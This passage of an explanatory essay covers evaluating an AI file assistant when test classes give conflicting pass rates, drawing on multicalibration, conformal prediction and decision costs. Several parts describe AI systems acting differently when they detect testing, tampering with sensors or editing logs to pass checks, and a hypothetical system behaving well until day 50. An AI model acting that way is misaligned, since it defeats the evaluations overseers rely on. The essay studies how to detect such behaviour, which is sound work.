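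Even a clear effect can be hard to interpret. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions. The model might therefore behave worse in real use than in tests. But checking whether it is being tested might also be part of how the model detects misuse. It would then make the same check in real use, and the suppression would have removed a working safeguard. Mowshowitz comments that it shouldn't be so difficult to find out which explanation is right.

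The file assistant's testers could train a probe on tested and real requests and apply it to the new one. If the probe classifies the new request as real, neither F nor A has tests of requests like it in this respect. The testers could also suppress the signal in some of the tested requests and see whether the pass rate changes. A small change would be mildly reassuring, though such interventions can miss backup mechanisms. Asking the assistant whether it thinks it's being tested is less useful, because its answer doesn't show whether it recognised the test while doing the job.

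Replaying real conversations reduces this problem too. OpenAI's researchers measured how often models seemed to take a conversation for a test. They found that the rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real traffic than the rate for traditional evaluations was.

### Correcting predictors where they disagree

If a company's predictions conflicted on thousands of requests, writing tests for every overlap would take a long time. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes a procedure for that situation. It treats each way of classifying cases as a predictor and uses the cases where two predictors disagree to find out which is wrong, rather than asking which class is right for a single case.

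A predictor is consistent with a class if its average prediction for that class is close to the actual rate. A predictor that is consistent with every class on a list is called multicalibrated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018) introduced the term and showed that such a predictor can always be found with a reasonable amount of data. But two multicalibrated predictors can still disagree about many individual cases.

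When that happens, Roth and Tolbert collect the cases where the two predictions differ by more than a margin ε. They split these cases by which predictor gives the higher number and take the larger group. In that group, the two average predictions differ by more than ε, so at least one of them must be more than ε/2 away from the actual rate. They correct that predictor and repeat until the two disagree by more than ε on at most a fraction ε of cases.

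For example, two predictors can be compared on the file assistant's records. One uses only features and predicts a pass rate of 98% for requests in F and 94% for all others. The other uses only attention pattern and predicts 40% for requests in A and 98% for all others. If predictions within five percentage points count as agreement, then among the tested requests, the two disagree only on the 50 in A. The feature predictor's figure for those is 94%, but the assistant passed 40%, so the feature predictor is wrong.

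The simplest correction lowers its prediction by 54 points wherever the two disagreed in that direction. This cuts its average squared error on the suite from 0.047 to 0.033. The two predictors are then within five points of each other on every tested request.

Each correction lowers a predictor's squared error by at least an amount proportional to ε³, and the error can't go below zero, so the process has to end. Both predictors finish at least as accurate as they began, which gives people on either side of a dispute a reason to accept the result. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how many details each case includes, so the testers could record every feature and attention weight without needing more requests for this step.

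In Roth and Tolbert's example, the squared error starts at no more than 0.1. Getting the predictors to agree within 0.05 on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence, then takes about 800 rounds and at most 34,000 samples. These figures are rough because the formulas behind them leave out constant factors. The sample count also depends on reusing samples carefully between rounds. With fresh samples each round, a similar calculation gives about 960,000.

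The procedure is most useful when disagreement is common. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) proposes it for medical predictions and describes three established scores for heart disease risk. Aspirin helps people at high risk but not those at low risk. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive it, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used. Data on those patients would show which scores were wrong, and for whom.

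The procedure settles much less about a single request. The two predictors also disagreed about the new request, so the correction lowers its feature-based prediction from 98% to 44%, close to the attention-based prediction of 40%. But all 50 outcomes used for the correction came from requests without F's features. If the assistant passes 98% of requests in the overlap, both predictions for those requests are far too low after the correction.

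More random samples would hardly help. The overlap probably makes up less than 0.3% of requests like those in the suite, so a guarantee about 95% of requests need not cover any of it. Lowering ε to 0.003 would raise the number of samples required from 34,000 to about 640 million. Testing the overlap directly would give a useful bound with 59 requests.

Roth and Tolbert accept this limit. Their procedure keeps two well-supported predictors from disagreeing on a large share of cases, but it doesn't determine the probability for any one case.

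### Acting on the worst class

Until they test the overlap, the testers could assume the new request will go as badly as its worst class suggests. Statisticians use a version of this rule in conformal prediction, which puts a margin around a prediction so that the truth falls inside it at a chosen rate.

Suppose the testers predict how many files the assistant will change and want to be right 95% of the time. For each tested request in a class, they record how far off the prediction was. They sort the *n* errors from smallest to largest and use the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the margin. For F's 200 requests that is the 191st error, and for A's 50 it is the 49th. Say these margins are 1 file for F and 20 files for A.

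*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) gives an input in several classes the widest of those classes' margins, with a small statistical adjustment. The new request would get a margin of 20 files. Every request then gets a margin at least as wide as that of each class it belongs to, so the 95% coverage holds in both F and A. The method needs no assumption about how features and attention interact.

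The widest margin can be much wider than necessary when some classes are less predictable than others, as Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu (2023) note in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning*. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) calls the approach potentially "severely conservative". Both papers offer methods that give narrower margins. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, show that when classes depend only on the inputs, as F and A do, all the extra width falls on requests in the overlap, because requests in just one class keep that class's margin.

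The rule can also overstate the prediction's accuracy in the overlap, because the 95% is an average over each whole class. The overlap is such a small part of F and A that the prediction could be wrong for every request in it and both guarantees would still hold. Acting on the lower of two pass rates has the same weakness, as the shortcuts example shows.

To extend the guarantee to the overlap, the testers would have to add the overlap as a class and have tests from it. For a class with five members, like class G (matching attribution graphs), the method would set the margin at the sixth-smallest error. There are only five errors, so the margin becomes unlimited. At 95%, a class needs at least 19 members to get a finite margin. Aldirawi and Guo prove that below that size, any fixed rule that uses only the class's own tests and has to work for all kinds of data must give the most cautious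 prediction possible, even if every test was clean.

The conformal guarantee needs only 19 tests, rather than 59, because it is weaker. It holds on average over all the samples the testers might have drawn, whereas 59 clean tests give 95% confidence based on the sample they drew.

Nobody can get around this by asking for a guarantee for each exact input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* recounts a proof that, without assumptions about the data, such a guarantee requires infinitely wide margins for almost every input that can vary continuously. The paper also shows that a guarantee for every possible class of inputs above a certain size is hardly easier to achieve. In essence, errors must be so rare overall that even if they all fell in one class, that class would still meet its target. To be right 95% of the time in every class that makes up at least 0.3%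 of requests, the testers would need to be right 99.985% of the time overall.

### Report a range, stop or say nothing?

The testers could instead report the whole range from 40% to 98%, or make no claim about the new request because of the conflict. Suppose a failure by the assistant takes 100 minutes to repair, and renaming the folder by hand takes the user 10 minutes. Letting the assistant go ahead then saves time on average if it fails less than 10% of the time, which would explain the company's 90% requirement.

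| Interim verdict | What it means for the new request | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Report the range | The pass rate is somewhere between 40% and 98% | Leaves the decision open: going ahead costs 2 to 60 minutes on average, stopping costs 10 |
| Act on the worst class | Assume 40% and stop the assistant | Wastes 8 minutes per request if the overlap behaves like F |
| Withhold the claim | No tests cover this combination | Needs a separate rule for what to do, and may apply to a great many requests |

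Stopping when the overlap behaves like F wastes 8 minutes, and going ahead when it behaves like A wastes 50. If those are the only two possibilities, the company should go ahead only if it thinks F's behaviour is at least 86% likely, and otherwise stop.

These verdicts also serve different purposes, so the company can use more than one. It can stop the assistant because of A's record and still tell an auditor that it has no evidence about the combination. It would be wrong to tell the auditor that the assistant passes 40% of such requests, since nobody has measured that.

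Whether to test further depends on how often such requests come in. If checking each result takes 10 minutes, 29 tests take 290 minutes. If the assistant handles these requests as well as those in F, the company saves 8 minutes on each one and recovers the testing time after 37 requests. For a single folder of invoices, the user should just rename the files.

Withholding differs most from the worst-class rule when both pass rates are acceptable. If F's rate were 98% and A's were 92%, an evaluator using the worst-class rule would let the assistant go ahead. An evaluator who withholds claims about untested combinations would still make no claim about this one. Withholding is safer in cases like the shortcuts, where both records look excellent and don't conflict.

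But an evaluator who withholds a prediction for every untested combination will soon make almost no predictions. Ten descriptions, each of which can match or fail to match, give 1,024 combinations, which is more than the number of requests in the suite. Testing each combination even the minimum 19 times would take 19,456 requests.

### Can we always tell two mechanisms apart?

Withholding a prediction when internal matches conflict works only if a difference in mechanism shows up as a conflict. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asks whether it always could. ARC studies how to notice when an AI system gets good-looking results for the wrong reason, for example by tampering with the sensors people use to check on it. The file assistant would do something similar if it passed a test by editing the log the testers read.

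ARC's best example of a hard case comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime. You pick a smaller number *a*, raise it to the power *n*, and divide the result by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, then *n* passes. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for most choices of *a*, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for all of them. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Someone who had only the Fermat test could not tell 561 from a prime, although they pass for different reasons.

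A better test can separate primes from composite numbers, such as 561, that can pass the Fermat test. If *n* is an odd prime, the only positive numbers below *n* whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *n* are 1 and *n* − 1. But 67² is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 can't be prime. The Rabin–Miller test checks for numbers like 67. ARC points out that the Fermat test doesn't automatically lead to this better one, and that for many years people had only the weaker kind.

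ARC hopes that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be told apart efficiently, and knows of no clear counterexample. But the post gives "maybe a 20% chance" that some precise version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If the claim is false, two requests could match on every description the testers know how to compute while the assistant passes them for different reasons. The testers would then see no conflict and have no reason to withhold anything.

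ARC wants guarantees that hold in the worst case, so its doubts don't show that such mechanisms are common in today's models. A more ordinary problem is that testers record only a few descriptions and would miss a conflict with any they left out. Finding no conflict is therefore only weak evidence that a claim is safe, though finding one is still a good reason to withhold the claim.

Withholding a prediction can also go too far, if it means giving no warning. On the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan imagined a system that checks the date every day and behaves well until day 50. If all the tests take place before day 50, the check always gives the same result. His guest Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, proposed raising an alarm whenever something that was constant in testing changes in use, even if nobody knows what the system will do next.

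Xu acknowledged that this would raise too many alarms. For example, a model tested in 2023 would trigger one on New Year's Day 2024. He wanted to ignore changes where the system still does the same kind of reasoning, such as when it adds larger numbers with the same method. Filan objected that with a broad enough description, everything counts as the same kind of reasoning, including waiting for a chance to misbehave and then taking it. Deciding how finely to distinguish mechanisms is the same problem as setting the similarity threshold, and neither of them had a way to do it.

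### Why fix the definitions first?

The model doesn't determine the threshold, so an evaluator who has seen the outcomes can choose one that removes an inconvenient conflict. Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and the new request has an average similarity of 0.88 to the attention patterns in A. Raising the threshold to 0.90, which the evaluator could defend as a stricter standard, takes the new request out of A. The prediction then rests on F's record alone and rises from 40% to 98%, although the assistant hasn't changed.

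The statistical guarantees depend on avoiding this. Aldirawi and Guo require fixing the classes before calculating the margins, and they warn that choosing the target error rate after seeing the class sizes needs separate justification. ARC mentions a related danger in its own work, that people can redraw the categories to avoid a counterexample as long as "distinct mechanisms" has no precise definition.

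Before looking at results, the testers should write down which descriptions they will compare, at which token, in which units and above which thresholds. They should also write down what counts as a pass, how many tests they will run, and what they will do if the records conflict. OpenAI's predictions for GPT-5.4 show that developers can commit themselves in this way even for a major release.

The testers can still replace a bad definition. If they discover from the failures in A that attention to the attachment matters much more than attention to anything else, they should use that finding. They can build a new class on it, provided they estimate its pass rate from requests that played no part in the discovery. Roth and Tolbert's procedure also creates new classes as it goes, from the cases where predictors disagree, and it needs either fresh data or special statistical methods to do so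 safely. If the testers expect to revise their definitions, they can set aside half of the requests at the start and leave those outcomes unread until the definitions are final.
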